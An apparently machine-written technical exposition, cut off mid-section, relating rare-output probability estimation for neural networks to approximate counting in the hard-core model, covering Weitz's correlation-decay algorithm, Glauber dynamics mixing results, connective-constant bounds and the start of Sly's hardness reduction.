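# Hardness thresholds in approximate counting and the estimation of rare neural network outputs

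## Rare outputs as partition functions

Approximate counting is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how closely an efficient algorithm can estimate the size of a collection too large to list, such as all the ways to choose vertices of a graph so that no two are adjacent. In the weighted version, which comes from statistical physics, each configuration of a physical model has a weight, and the sum of all the weights is the model's partition function, written Z. For several of these sums, an efficient algorithm can reach any desired precision as long as one parameter stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, no efficient algorithm can do so on every instance, assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms.

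Low probability estimation, a problem from machine learning safety research, means estimating how often a neural network gives a specified output on random inputs when that output is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. The probability is again a sum over exponentially many terms, one for each possible input. For a simple kind of network, it equals the partition function of a well-studied physical model times an easily computed factor, so the theorems about counting apply directly.

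### Estimating a rare event

Wu and Hilton (2024) formalize the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model M, a distribution D over its inputs, and a property C that equals 1 for the outputs of interest and 0 for all others, the task is to efficiently estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. If that probability is well above 1/N, N random samples are enough to estimate it. If it is far below 1/N, the estimate from N samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Wu and Hilton care about events this rare because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and the inputs may shift towards those that produce bad outputs, sometimes because an adversary is looking for them.

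How hard the estimation is depends on the kind of error allowed. An estimate with additive error δ lies within δ of the true value P, so zero is an acceptable estimate whenever P is below δ. An estimate A with relative error ε lies within a factor e^ε of the true value, e^(−ε)·P ≤ A ≤ e^ε·P, which for ε = 0.1 means about 10 per cent either way. *Computing the Probability of Intersection* (Barvinok, 2025) converts between the two by taking logarithms, since an additive error of ε in ln P is a relative error of ε in P.

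Random sampling can estimate P to within a small additive error with little compute. With N draws, the sample mean is typically within about 1/√N of P for any network and distribution, so a million draws reduce the error to at most about 0.001. The typical relative error, however, is about 1/√(NP), so estimating P to within 10 per cent takes about 100/P draws. The hardness thresholds in this subject all concern relative error, because sampling achieves small additive error in every case.

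Wu and Hilton also score estimates by relative error. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio p/q. If p is 10^-100 and q is 10^-10, the squared error is only about 10^-20, but this loss is about 206. The loss also penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. For a large factor r, it is roughly r when the estimate is too low by that factor and roughly ln r when it is too high.

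### The hard-core model

An independent set of a graph is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge. The hard-core model gives each independent set I the weight λ^|I|, where |I| is the number of vertices in I and the activity λ is a positive number. Its partition function is

Z(λ) = Σ_I λ^|I|,

with the sum running over all independent sets, the empty one included. Dividing each weight by Z turns the weights into probabilities. At λ = 1 every independent set weighs the same and Z simply counts them; a larger λ favours larger sets. A graph that consists of two vertices and the edge between them has three independent sets (the empty set and each vertex alone), so its partition function is 1 + 2λ.

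The hard-core model takes its name from physics. *The hard-core model in graph theory* (Davies and Kang, 2025) describes it as a discrete gas of fixed-size particles that cannot overlap and otherwise exert no force on one another. A vertex in the set is a site that a particle occupies. Like many authors, Davies and Kang call λ the fugacity.

The link with rare events takes two lines. Switch each of the n vertices on independently with probability p = λ/(1+λ), so that the odds of "on" against "off" are λ to 1. The chance that exactly the vertices of a given set I come up on is

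p^|I| · (1−p)^(n−|I|) = (1−p)^n · (p/(1−p))^|I| = λ^|I| / (1+λ)^n.

Adding this up over all independent sets gives

P(no edge has both ends on) = Z(λ) / (1+λ)^n.

Jenssen, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *The replica symmetric solution for hypergraph independent sets in the critical regime*, state the identity as an observation with a one-line proof. Their version is for hypergraphs, in which an edge may join more than two vertices. Davies and Kang work in the other direction, starting from the coin flips. They keep only the outcomes in which no edge has both ends on, and find that these follow the hard-core model exactly. Drawing typical examples of the rare event is therefore the same as sampling from the hard-core model.

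Since (1+λ)^n can be calculated exactly, a relative error of ε in P gives the same relative error in Z. An additive error in P, however, becomes (1+λ)^n times as large in Z. With fair coins and 96 vertices, that factor is 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28.

### A network that checks edges

The event "no edge has both ends on" is easy to write as the output of a small neural network. Let x_v be 1 if vertex v is on and 0 if it is off. For each edge uv put in one hidden unit that computes

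h_uv = ReLU(x_u + x_v − 1),

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. If both ends are off the unit receives −1 and gives 0; if one is on it receives 0 and gives 0; if both are on it gives 1. The sum S of the hidden units is thus the number of edges with both ends on. An output unit that computes ReLU(1 − S) equals 1 when S = 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The network fires exactly on the independent sets, and its firing probability on coin-flip inputs is Z(λ)/(1+λ)^n. Estimating that probability with small relative error and approximating Z with small relative error are one and the same task.

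*Uniqueness of Gibbs Measures for Continuous Hardcore Models* (2017) defines the model by the same inequality, x_u + x_v ≤ 1 on every edge. Wu and Hilton remark that estimating a partition function over sequences of tokens is a more general case of low probability estimation. The edge-checking network, however, is an illustration constructed for this comparison rather than a result from the literature, and the three cases above are its full proof.

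In this construction the activity λ sets only the bias of the input coins, not the network's weights, so a threshold in λ is a threshold in how often the inputs are on. The graph determines which inputs feed which hidden units, so if no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, no input feeds more than Δ hidden units. The same construction covers hypergraphs. Jenssen and colleagues start by asking how likely a random graph is to contain no triangle. In the corresponding network, each possible edge is an input coin and each possible triangle is a hidden unit ReLU(x_a + x_b + x_c − 2).

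For example, the complete bipartite graph K_{3,3} has three vertices on each side and an edge from every left vertex to every right one. An independent set cannot contain vertices from both sides, so it must be a subset of one side. Each side has 8 subsets, and the empty set is counted twice, so there are 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 independent sets. With fair coins (λ = 1), all 64 subsets of the six vertices are equally likely, and the network fires with probability 15/64 ≈ 0.234. A few hundred random draws would be enough to estimate this probability.

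For sixteen disjoint copies of K_{3,3}, the network has 96 inputs and 144 hidden units. It fires only if every copy is free of bad edges, which happens with probability (15/64)^16, or about 8.3 × 10^-11. On average, it takes about 12 billion draws to see the network fire once, and estimating the probability to within 10 per cent of its value takes over a trillion. Wu and Hilton used 2^32 draws, about four billion, to establish the true probabilities in their experiments on small transformers. With that many draws, this network would most likely never fire.

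The output in this instance is rare, but its probability is easy to compute exactly. Because the copies share no vertex, the probability is the sixteenth power of the probability for one copy. Rarity makes sampling impractical, but whether every other efficient method also fails depends on the graph and on λ.

### What "hard to approximate" means

Computing Z exactly is infeasible in general. Jain, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate counting and sampling via local central limit theorems*, recall that counting independent sets is #P-hard even on graphs of bounded degree, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The realistic aim is an efficient approximation scheme, which takes a graph and an ε and returns an estimate with relative error at most ε, in time polynomial in the size of the graph and in 1/ε. The scheme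 is called an FPTAS if it is deterministic, and an FPRAS if it may use random numbers and fail with some small probability.

To show that no such scheme exists, complexity theorists relate its existence to NP, the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. "Does this graph have an independent set of 40 vertices?" is in NP because the 40 vertices are the certificate. RP is the class of yes/no problems for which some randomized polynomial-time algorithm returns "yes" at least half the time when that is the right answer, and never when it is wrong. Every problem in RP is also in NP. Hardly anyone expects the converse, because it would give fast randomized algorithms for thousands of problems where researchers have found none in decades.

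Approximating a quantity is NP-hard if an efficient approximator, used as a subroutine, would solve every problem in NP efficiently. For randomized approximators the conclusion usually reads "there is no FPRAS unless NP = RP". It may seem odd that a rough estimate of a number could settle a yes/no question, but a crude version of the argument is short. Let α be the size of the largest independent set in a graph with n vertices; finding α is a standard NP-hard problem. Choose the enormous activity λ = 2^(n+3). The sum Z has at least one term equal to λ^α and at most 2^n terms, none of them larger, so

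λ^α ≤ Z ≤ 2^n · λ^α.

Increasing α by one multiplies both ends of this range by 2^(n+3), and the new range starts a factor of 8 above the top of the old one. An estimate of Z within a factor of 2 therefore determines α.

That argument needs an activity that grows exponentially with the size of the graph, which for the network means input coins that almost always come up on. The more important theorems concern a fixed activity and a fixed maximum degree, and they are much harder to prove. For graphs of maximum degree 3, the threshold between easy and hard is λ = 4, which corresponds to coins that come up on four times in five. The fair-coin examples above have λ = 1, well within the easy range.

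Allowing a rougher estimate does not make the problem easier. If a graph has partition function Z, then k disjoint copies of it have partition function Z^k. Taking the k-th root of an estimate of Z^k that is within a factor of 2 gives an estimate of Z within a factor of 2^(1/k). With 70 copies, the error is about 1 per cent. An algorithm that always estimated the hard-core model's partition function within a factor of 2 could therefore estimate it to any desired accuracy with only polynomially more computation.

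NP-hardness theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every graph in a class, but most graphs in that class may still be easy. The source of the difficulty also varies by model. Barvinok points out that for general families of bad events, it can be hard even to decide whether the probability of avoiding them all is above zero. In the hard-core model, this probability is always positive because the empty set is independent, so the only difficulty is estimating how large it is.

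### Estimates from structure

If sampling fails, the remaining option is to estimate the probability from the network's structure. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise. Their main idea is to estimate the average of the product of two quantities X and Y as the product of their averages unless a relation between them is known, and to revise the estimate when someone points one out.

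Christiano and colleagues' leading example is the count of twin primes, pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating the two events as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)^2 for the pair. Nobody can prove that this is close to the truth, but there are known corrections. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime. Combining this correction with smaller ones raises the estimate by about 30 per cent, and the corrected figure agrees with computer counts. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 gives a badly wrong answer, because one of the two is always even. The method is useful but fallible, and Christiano and colleagues call its conclusions defeasible.

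Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally specified quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. The estimator always returns a number, which new arguments may change, whereas a proof checker returns "true", "false" or nothing. They list properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Its estimates should add up as averages do, be consistent with proven facts, and not change in response to irrelevant or repeated arguments. It should also presume independence where no argument points to a dependence. They knew of no estimator with all of these properties.

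The list deliberately omits the requirement that each valid argument bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a correct argument can make an estimate worse. For example, let the quantity be A + B + C, where each term is +1 or −1, and let the initial estimate be 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true value is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

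They propose Boolean circuits with random input bits as a test case. These circuits are closely related to the edge-checking network. The simplest estimator works through the circuit gate by gate and treats each gate's inputs as independent. In their small worked example, it returns 30/64 when the true probability is 2/8, because it ignores that two of the gates share an input. Reasoning from structure is attractive because it could estimate probabilities too small for sampling. Distinguishing 2^-256 from 2^-512 would take about 2^256 random samples, but for many circuits a short argument is enough.

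On the edge-checking network, each hidden unit is active with probability p^2, so for m edges the gate-by-gate method gives (1 − p^2)^m as the estimate of the firing probability. For K_{3,3} and fair coins, the estimate is (3/4)^9 = 0.075, while the true probability is 0.234. The error compounds over copies, and with sixteen of them the estimate is 1.0 × 10^-18 while the true probability is 8.3 × 10^-11, about 80 million times larger.

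Treating the edges as independent can only underestimate the probability that no edge is bad, meaning that no edge has both ends on. For two edges that meet at a vertex u, with fair coins, at least one edge is bad only when u is on together with at least one of its two neighbours. The chance that neither is bad is therefore 5/8, whereas independence would give 9/16. The true probability is higher because a single "off" at u prevents both edges from being bad. *On the probability of nonexistence in binomial subsets* (Mousset, Noever and colleagues, 2017) derives the general lower bound from the Harris inequality, a classical result on events that all become more likely as more coins come up on. The standard upper bound to go with it, Janson's inequality, is exp(−μ + Δ_2), where μ is the expected number of bad edges and Δ_2 is the sum, over all pairs of edges that share a vertex, of the probability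 that both are bad. For K_{3,3} with fair coins, μ and Δ_2 are both 9/4, so the upper bound is 1, which gives no information.

The upper bound is tighter for regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours. Davies and Kang recount how Kahn and Zhao proved that disjoint copies of K_{3,3} have the most independent sets of any graph with the same number of vertices in which every vertex has three neighbours. Together with the Harris bound, this result implies that, with fair coins, every such graph on 96 vertices gives a firing probability between 1.0 × 10^-18 and 8.3 × 10^-11. The independent product equals the lower end of this range for all of these graphs.

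Where a graph falls within that range depends on how its edges fit together. Replacing the sixteen copies of K_{3,3} with twenty-four copies of K_4, which is four vertices with every pair joined, makes the network fire 110 times less often. Each K_4 has 5 independent sets among its 16 vertex subsets, so the firing probability is (5/16)^24, about 7.5 × 10^-13. The two networks have the same number of inputs and hidden units, and each input feeds the same number of hidden units. Both graphs also have 288 pairs of edges that share a vertex. They first differ in groups of three edges, because K_4 contains triangles and K_{3,3} does not. An estimator that tracks only single edges and pairs will therefore give both networks the same probability.

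Christiano and colleagues let an estimator take this kind of information as arguments, but don't specify where the arguments come from. The Alignment Research Center, where they wrote the paper, later conjectured a matching sampling principle, which also gives the estimator suitable advice about the model. The hardness theorems apply to finding the arguments and computing an estimate from them as a combined task. If an efficient procedure could do both, and its estimate had small relative error for every graph of a given maximum degree at an activity past the threshold, then NP would equal RP.

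## Counting independent sets below the threshold: Weitz's algorithm

Below the threshold, an efficient procedure can both extract the relevant structure from the graph and turn it into an estimate of Z with a proven error bound. Weitz (2006), in *Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold*, gave one for every graph of maximum degree Δ ≥ 3 and every activity λ smaller than

λ_c(Δ) = (Δ−1)^(Δ−1) / (Δ−2)^Δ.

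For fixed Δ and λ, Weitz's deterministic algorithm achieves any relative error ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. The best earlier result for general graphs used random sampling and covered λ only up to 2/(Δ−2).

| Maximum degree Δ | λ_c(Δ) | Earlier limit 2/(Δ−2) | Chance that a coin comes up "on" at λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 27/16 ≈ 1.69 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 256/243 ≈ 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
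| 6 | 3125/4096 ≈ 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

For the edge-checking network with fair coins, λ is 1, which is below λ_c for degrees up to 5 and above it for degree 6. Estimating the firing probability with small relative error is therefore tractable when each input enters at most five checks, though λ_c at degree 5 exceeds 1 by only about 5 per cent. Theorems proved after Weitz's paper show that the problem is NP-hard when six checks are allowed; Weitz could cite NP-hardness with fair coins only for degree 25. For large Δ, the threshold is close to e/Δ, so to stay below it the coins must be biased until an input has, on average, fewer than about 2.7 neighbours that come up on.

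### One vertex at a time

The empty set has weight 1, so its probability in the hard-core model is 1/Z. The empty set occurs when every vertex is off, and the chain rule of probability splits that event into steps:

1/Z = P(v_1 off) · P(v_2 off | v_1 off) · P(v_3 off | v_1, v_2 off) · …

A vertex known to be off places no constraint on the others, so each factor is the probability that one vertex is off in the graph that remains after deleting the earlier ones. A triangle with λ = 1 has four independent sets, and a given vertex is off in three of them. Deleting that vertex leaves a single edge, where a given vertex is off in two of the three independent sets. Deleting another leaves a lone vertex, which is off in one of its two independent sets. The product is 3/4 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/4, which equals 1/Z because Z = 4.

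If each of the n factors has a relative error of about ε/n, the product has a relative error of about ε. So we only need to estimate the probability p that a given vertex is on.

On a tree this is easy. Weitz works with the odds R = p/(1−p). Suppose the root has children 1, …, d, and let R_i be the odds that child i is on when its own subtree stands alone. If the root is off, the subtrees are free. If the root is on, it contributes a factor λ but every child must be off, which has probability 1/(1+R_i) in subtree i. Hence

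R = λ · ∏ 1/(1+R_i).

A leaf has odds λ, a vertex fixed to be on has odds ∞, and one fixed to be off has odds 0. Working upwards from the leaves gives the exact odds at the root.

### Turning a graph into a tree

In a graph with cycles, the neighbours of v may depend on each other even after v is fixed, and the product formula fails. Belief propagation applies the formula anyway and is only approximate on such graphs. To make the formula exact, Weitz replaces v with d copies, one for each neighbour, and gives each copy the activity λ^(1/d), so that the copies together have the same weight as v. The odds that v is on equal the probability that all copies are on divided by the probability that all are off.

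We now switch the copies from off to on one at a time. The ratio becomes a product of d ratios. In the i-th ratio, the copies before i are on, those after i are off, and only copy i is undecided. Copy i touches a single neighbour u_i, so its ratio is λ^(1/d)/(1+R_i), where R_i is the odds of u_i with copy i removed and the other copies fixed as above. Multiplying the d ratios gives λ · ∏ 1/(1+R_i) again. We then apply the same step to each u_i and to its neighbours in turn. This recursion ends because each step leaves one fewer undecided vertex.

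The calculation is the same as the tree recursion on the tree of self-avoiding walks from v, which are paths that never visit a vertex twice. When a path returns to an earlier vertex, the branch stops at a leaf with a fixed value. Under any fixed ordering of the neighbours, the leaf is on if the path came back through an earlier neighbour than the one it left by, and off if it came back through a later one.

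The triangle shows how these leaves work. The root is a, its neighbours are ordered b then c, and λ = 1. The path a–b–c–a returns through the later neighbour, so its leaf is off, which gives c odds of 1 and b odds of 1/(1+1) = 1/2. The path a–c–b–a returns through the earlier neighbour, so its leaf is on, which gives b odds of 0 and c odds of 1. The root therefore has odds 1/(1+1/2) · 1/(1+1) = 1/3, so a is on with probability 1/4, the correct value.

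### Cutting the tree off

The walk tree can have exponentially many vertices, as expected of an exact method for a #P-hard problem. Weitz stops at depth ℓ and replaces the odds there with the trivial bounds 0 and ∞. Since the recursion is decreasing in each R_i, upper bounds on the children give a lower bound on the parent, and lower bounds give an upper bound. Repeating this up the tree bounds the odds at the root from both sides. The final output is a pair of guaranteed bounds Z_1 ≤ Z ≤ Z_2, which heuristic estimators do not provide.

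With λ = 1, a vertex has odds 4/11 in K_{3,3} and 1/4 in K_4. The two walk trees are identical when cut off at depth two, so both give the interval from 1/8 to 1 for the odds. At depth three the triangles of K_4 close and produce fixed leaves, while the shortest cycles of K_{3,3} close only at depth four. Each further level brings in longer cycles. The question is how many levels are needed before the rest no longer matter.

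### Where the threshold comes from

The answer depends on how strongly the far end of the tree influences the root. Take the infinite tree in which every vertex has Δ neighbours, so that each vertex below the root has b = Δ − 1 children. If all the children have odds R, the parent has odds

f(R) = λ/(1+R)^b.

For Δ = 3 and λ = 1, starting from R = 0 and applying f repeatedly gives 1, 0.25, 0.64, 0.37, 0.53, 0.43, 0.49. The values alternate above and below 0.466 and converge to it. For λ = 6 the same procedure gives 6, 0.12, 4.8, 0.18, 4.3, and eventually alternates between 3.73 and 0.27. In a deep tree, the vertex at the top is therefore on with probability 79 or 21 per cent, depending on whether the number of levels is odd or even, so the influence of the bottom level does not vanish however far away it is.

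If Δ = 3 and two different values x and y alternate, then x(1+y)^2 = λ and y(1+x)^2 = λ. Subtracting gives (x−y)(1−xy) = 0, so xy = 1. The first equation then becomes λ = x + 1/x + 2, which exceeds 4 for every positive x other than 1. Alternation therefore occurs exactly when λ > 4.

For general Δ, the slope of f at its fixed point r (the value with f(r) = r) gives the same threshold. Differentiating,

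|f′(r)| = b·λ/(1+r)^(b+1) = b · r/(1+r).

A small error in the children's odds shrinks when passed to the parent if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The number equals 1 when r = 1/(b−1), and substituting this into λ = r(1+r)^b gives λ = b^b/(b−1)^(b+1), which is λ_c(Δ). Since each child of an off vertex is on with probability r/(1+r), an off vertex at the threshold has on average exactly one of its b children on.

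Up to and including λ_c, the influence of the boundary on the root tends to zero as the boundary moves away. The infinite tree then has only one hard-core distribution, a property physicists call uniqueness. Strictly below λ_c the influence decays exponentially with distance, which is called correlation decay. Weitz credits the result to Kelly's 1985 work on communication networks. The result describes correlations and does not imply that counting on trees becomes hard above λ_c, since the same recursion counts the independent sets of any finite tree in linear time at every λ.

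### Why no graph does worse than the regular tree

The walk tree of a graph of maximum degree Δ fits inside the infinite regular tree of degree Δ. Adding a missing branch with its top vertex fixed to be off doesn't affect the rest of the tree. Fixing a vertex to be on has the same effect on the rest as fixing all its neighbours to be off. The walk tree from any vertex of any such graph can therefore be treated as the regular tree with some vertices fixed to be off, and distances from the root are the same as in the graph.

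The remaining step is to show that holding extra vertices off never makes the root more sensitive to the far boundary. This is not true of every model. In the ferromagnetic Ising model with an external field, for example, fixing nearby spins can move a vertex into a range where it reacts more strongly to distant ones. Weitz proves the claim for the hard-core model by induction on depth. He considers the ratio of the largest to the smallest odds that boundaries at depth ℓ can produce at the root, and shows that lowering the activity at any set of vertices, even to zero, never increases this ratio. The proof needs the tree to start with the same activity at every vertex, because lowering activities from an uneven start can increase the sensitivity.

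Correlation decay on the regular tree thus carries over to all graphs of the same maximum degree, and its rate determines the running time. If the influence shrinks by a factor of e^(−α) per level, a depth of about ln(n/ε)/α reduces the error to ε/n. The tree then has about b^(ln(n/ε)/α) = (n/ε)^(ln b/α) vertices, and the algorithm builds one such tree for each of the n factors. For a 96-vertex graph of maximum degree 3 with fair coins and ε = 0.1, about 15 levels are enough, which gives tens of thousands of tree vertices per factor.

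Weitz's algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponent can be large. Putting the slope of f into his bound gives, for fair coins, a running time of about n^2.5 at degree 3, n^6.8 at degree 4 and n^71 at degree 5. At degree 3 with λ = 3.9, just short of the threshold, the exponent is about 110. These are worst-case guarantees. Weitz notes that, because the algorithm computes both ends of its interval, one can deepen the tree a level at a time and stop once the interval is narrow enough. On many graphs this may happen much earlier than the worst case requires. The exponent also grows with the logarithm of the maximum degree, so the bound is no longer polynomial when degrees grow with n.

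### Glauber dynamics

Glauber dynamics, a randomized method, is much faster. It starts from any independent set and repeatedly picks a random vertex. If a neighbour is on, the vertex stays off. Otherwise the method sets the vertex on with probability λ/(1+λ) and off with probability 1/(1+λ), whatever its previous state. For the network, this means resampling one input at a time and keeping it off if turning it on would create a bad edge, so the network fires at every step. In the long run, the sets the dynamics visits follow the hard-core distribution. The mixing time is the number of steps, from the worst starting point, until the distribution of the current set is within total variation distance 1/4 of the hard-core distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

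Researchers long conjectured that the mixing time is polynomial all the way up to λ_c, but for general graphs the proofs stopped at 2/(Δ−2). Weitz's theorem implied rapid mixing only for graphs whose neighbourhoods grow slowly, such as lattices. Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *Spectral Independence in High-Dimensional Expanders and Applications to the Hardcore Model*, closed the gap with a new way of measuring correlation. For each pair of vertices i and j they define the influence

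Ψ(i, j) = P(j on | i on) − P(j on | i off),

and arrange these numbers in a matrix with zeros on the diagonal. A distribution is η-spectrally independent if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is at most η. For independent coins every entry is zero. At the other extreme, let a distribution choose with equal probability between "the first half of the vertices on, the rest off" and the reverse. The largest eigenvalue is then n − 1, and a chain that changes one vertex at a time has no way across.

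Their main theorem converts influence into speed. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is at most η_0 for the distribution itself, at most η_1 after fixing any one vertex, and so on. Then the spectral gap of Glauber dynamics, the difference between 1 and the second-largest eigenvalue of its transition matrix, is at least

(1/n) · ∏ (1 − η_i/(n−i−1)), with i running from 0 to n−2.

A larger gap means faster mixing. Suppose every η_i stays below a constant η, except in a few steps at the end, which a separate bound covers. Then the product shrinks only like n^(−η), and the mixing time is polynomial.

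The influences stay bounded below λ_c, and the reason is easiest to see on the regular tree. A child is off whenever its parent is on, and is on with probability p = r/(1+r) when its parent is off. A vertex's influence on its child is therefore −p, on a grandchild p^2, and at distance ℓ it has size p^ℓ. A vertex has Δ·b^(ℓ−1) others at distance ℓ, so its total influence is a geometric series with ratio b·p, the same number as the slope of the recursion. The series converges exactly when λ is below λ_c. With fair coins the total is about 2.6 at degree 3 and about 63 at degree 5. Anari and colleagues prove a similar bound for all graphs, and it depends only on how far λ is below λ_c.

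The first bounds on the mixing time had very large exponents. *Rapid Mixing of Glauber Dynamics up to Uniqueness via Contraction* (2020) improved the bound to n^(2+32/δ) for λ ≤ (1−δ)λ_c, but the exponent is still about 632 for fair coins at degree 5. Chen, Liu and Vigoda (2020) then proved in *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics* that on the order of n log n steps are enough for any constant maximum degree, though the constant grows very quickly with the degree. *Localization Schemes* (2022) gave the first n log n bound for the ordinary dynamics with a constant that depends only on δ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* that the mixing time is still polynomial at λ_c itself.

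### From samples to a count

Samples from the hard-core model give an estimate of Z through the same product as before. We estimate P(v_i off | v_1, …, v_(i−1) off) by deleting the earlier vertices, running Glauber dynamics on the remaining graph, and recording how often v_i is off. Each factor is at least 1/(1+λ), because a vertex is off with at least that probability whatever the state of its neighbours. For the sixteen copies of K_{3,3} with fair coins, the method estimates 96 probabilities of at least one half instead of a single probability of 8.3 × 10^-11.

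The number of samples needed follows from adding up the variances of the factors. With N samples per factor, the squared relative error is at most about λ/N for each factor and about nλ/N for the product. For 96 vertices, fair coins and an error of 10 per cent, N = 9,600 is enough, which makes about 920,000 samples in total. Each sample requires a separate run of the chain, but the total work is still small compared with a trillion direct draws.

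Conversely, given good estimates of Z, one can draw a sample by deciding v_1 with a coin of the right bias, then v_2 given the result, and so on. Approximate counting and approximate sampling are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors.

Annealing turns samples into a count with less computation. It raises the activity λ in small steps from 0, where Z = 1, to its target value. The ratio Z(λ′)/Z(λ) is the average of (λ′/λ)^|I| over independent sets I drawn at activity λ, and for a small step this average needs few samples. *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) uses annealing to count at fixed accuracy, with the same running-time bound as sampling up to logarithmic factors. *Subquadratic Counting via Perfect Marginal Sampling* (2026) counts in less than quadratic time, but only for λ < 1/(Δ−1). At degree 3, this means each coin comes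 up "on" with probability less than 1/3.

### Lattices and the connective constant

Approximate counting is easy below λ_c(Δ) on every graph of maximum degree Δ, and on a particular graph it may stay easy well above that value. The square lattice has degree 4, for which λ_c is 1.69. *Phase Coexistence for the Hard-Core Model on ℤ²* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that uniqueness on the lattice is proven up to λ = 2.538 and that the transition has long been conjectured to lie near 3.796. Expressed as a coin's chance of landing "on", these three values are 63, 72 and 79 per cent.

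The gain comes from counting walks more carefully. In the regular tree of degree 4, every vertex below the root has three children. On the square lattice, many of these continuations run back into the path, so the walk tree has fewer branches. The connective constant is in effect the average number of children in the walk tree. It is defined as the limit of N(ℓ)^(1/ℓ) as ℓ grows, where N(ℓ) is the number of self-avoiding walks of length ℓ from a vertex. It is at most Δ − 1, and for the square lattice it is about 2.68.

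*Spatial mixing and approximation algorithms for graphs with bounded connective constant* (Sinclair, Srivastava and Yin, 2013) showed that this average can largely replace the maximum degree. *Spatial mixing and the connective constant* (Sinclair, Srivastava and colleagues, 2014) closed the remaining gap. Its algorithm is an efficient approximation scheme for every λ below d^d/(d−1)^(d+1), where d is the connective constant. This is Weitz's formula with d in place of Δ − 1. Earlier proofs bounded the error at a vertex by the largest error among its children, which ignores how many children there are. The new proofs use a sum of squares over the children instead.

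| Lattice | Degree | λ_c from the degree alone | Connective constant | Tractable below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 4.0 | 1.848 | 4.976 |
| Square | 4 | 1.69 | 2.679 | 2.082 (2.538 with a finer analysis) |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.762 | 4.251 | 0.961 |
| Cubic | 6 | 0.762 | 4.739 | 0.822 |
| Six-dimensional cubic | 12 | 0.285 | 10.889 | 0.288 |

The triangular and cubic lattices have the same degree, but walks on the triangular lattice run into themselves sooner, so its bound is higher. In six dimensions, walks rarely run into themselves and the gain almost vanishes. With fair coins, the triangular lattice falls just outside the guaranteed range, although nobody has shown that counting there is hard.

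The connective constant also works for graphs with no useful bound on the degree. In a random graph that joins each pair of n vertices independently with probability d/n, the average degree is about d, but the largest degree grows slowly with n, so for large n Weitz's condition fails at any fixed λ. The connective constant of such a graph is close to d with high probability, and Sinclair and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm for every λ < λ_c(d+1), the threshold of a tree with d children per vertex. An edge-checking network with a few heavily used inputs can therefore remain tractable if a typical input enters few checks. The threshold cannot be raised for all graphs with a given connective constant unless NP = RP, because the hard instances of maximum degree Δ have connective constant at most Δ − 1.

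Random regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same degree, offer no such gain because they have few short cycles and their walk trees look like the regular tree. Some algorithms still go past λ_c on typical random regular graphs. One approach, Barvinok's interpolation method, treats Z as a polynomial in a complex variable λ. If Z has no zeros near the real segment from 0 to the target activity, a few Taylor coefficients determine ln Z accurately, and they can be computed from small connected pieces of the graph. Other researchers have used this method to reprove Weitz's theorem. *Zero-freeness for Random Regular Graphs up to the Replica Symmetry Breaking Threshold* (2026) proves that, for random regular graphs, such a zero-free region extends beyond λ_c to the density at which physicists expect the simplest statistical description of a typical independent set to fail.

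*Sampling from the Hardcore Model on Random Regular Bipartite Graphs* (2026) gives an algorithm for these graphs that works at activities up to order 1/√Δ. At Δ = 10,000 this is around 0.01, while λ_c is about 0.0003. Above λ_c, local chains such as Glauber dynamics can take exponentially long on these graphs, because a typical independent set has most of its vertices on one side and a local chain rarely moves to sets concentrated on the other. The algorithm avoids this move by grouping independent sets by how many vertices they have on each side and estimating the contribution of each side's group separately.

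## Counting independent sets above the threshold: Sly's reduction

Random bipartite graphs, on which Glauber dynamics can take exponentially long above λ_c, are also the main component of Sly's (2010) hardness proof. *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* shows that for every Δ ≥ 3 there is an ε(Δ) > 0 such that, unless NP = RP, the hard-core partition function on graphs of maximum degree Δ has no FPRAS for activities between λ_c(Δ) and λ_c(Δ) + ε(Δ). Since Weitz's algorithm works up to λ_c, the problem changes from easy to hard exactly where the infinite tree loses uniqueness. Physicists and computer scientists had suspected that computational and phase transitions coincide in several models, and this was the first case to be proved.

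Sly's proof is a reduction from MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Sly replaces each vertex with a large random bipartite graph that acts as a two-position switch, and connects the switches along the original graph's edges. The partition function of the resulting graph then determines the maximum cut.

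### The two phases of a random bipartite graph

Take a left side and a right side of n vertices each, and join them by Δ random perfect matchings, each of which pairs every left vertex with one right vertex. Consider the independent sets with αn vertices on the left and βn on the right. Their total weight, averaged over the random choice of graph, is

λ^((α+β)n) · C(n, αn) · C(n, βn) · [C(n−αn, βn) / C(n, βn)]^Δ,

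where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first two binomial coefficients count the ways to choose the vertices. The bracket is the probability that one matching joins no chosen left vertex to a chosen right vertex.

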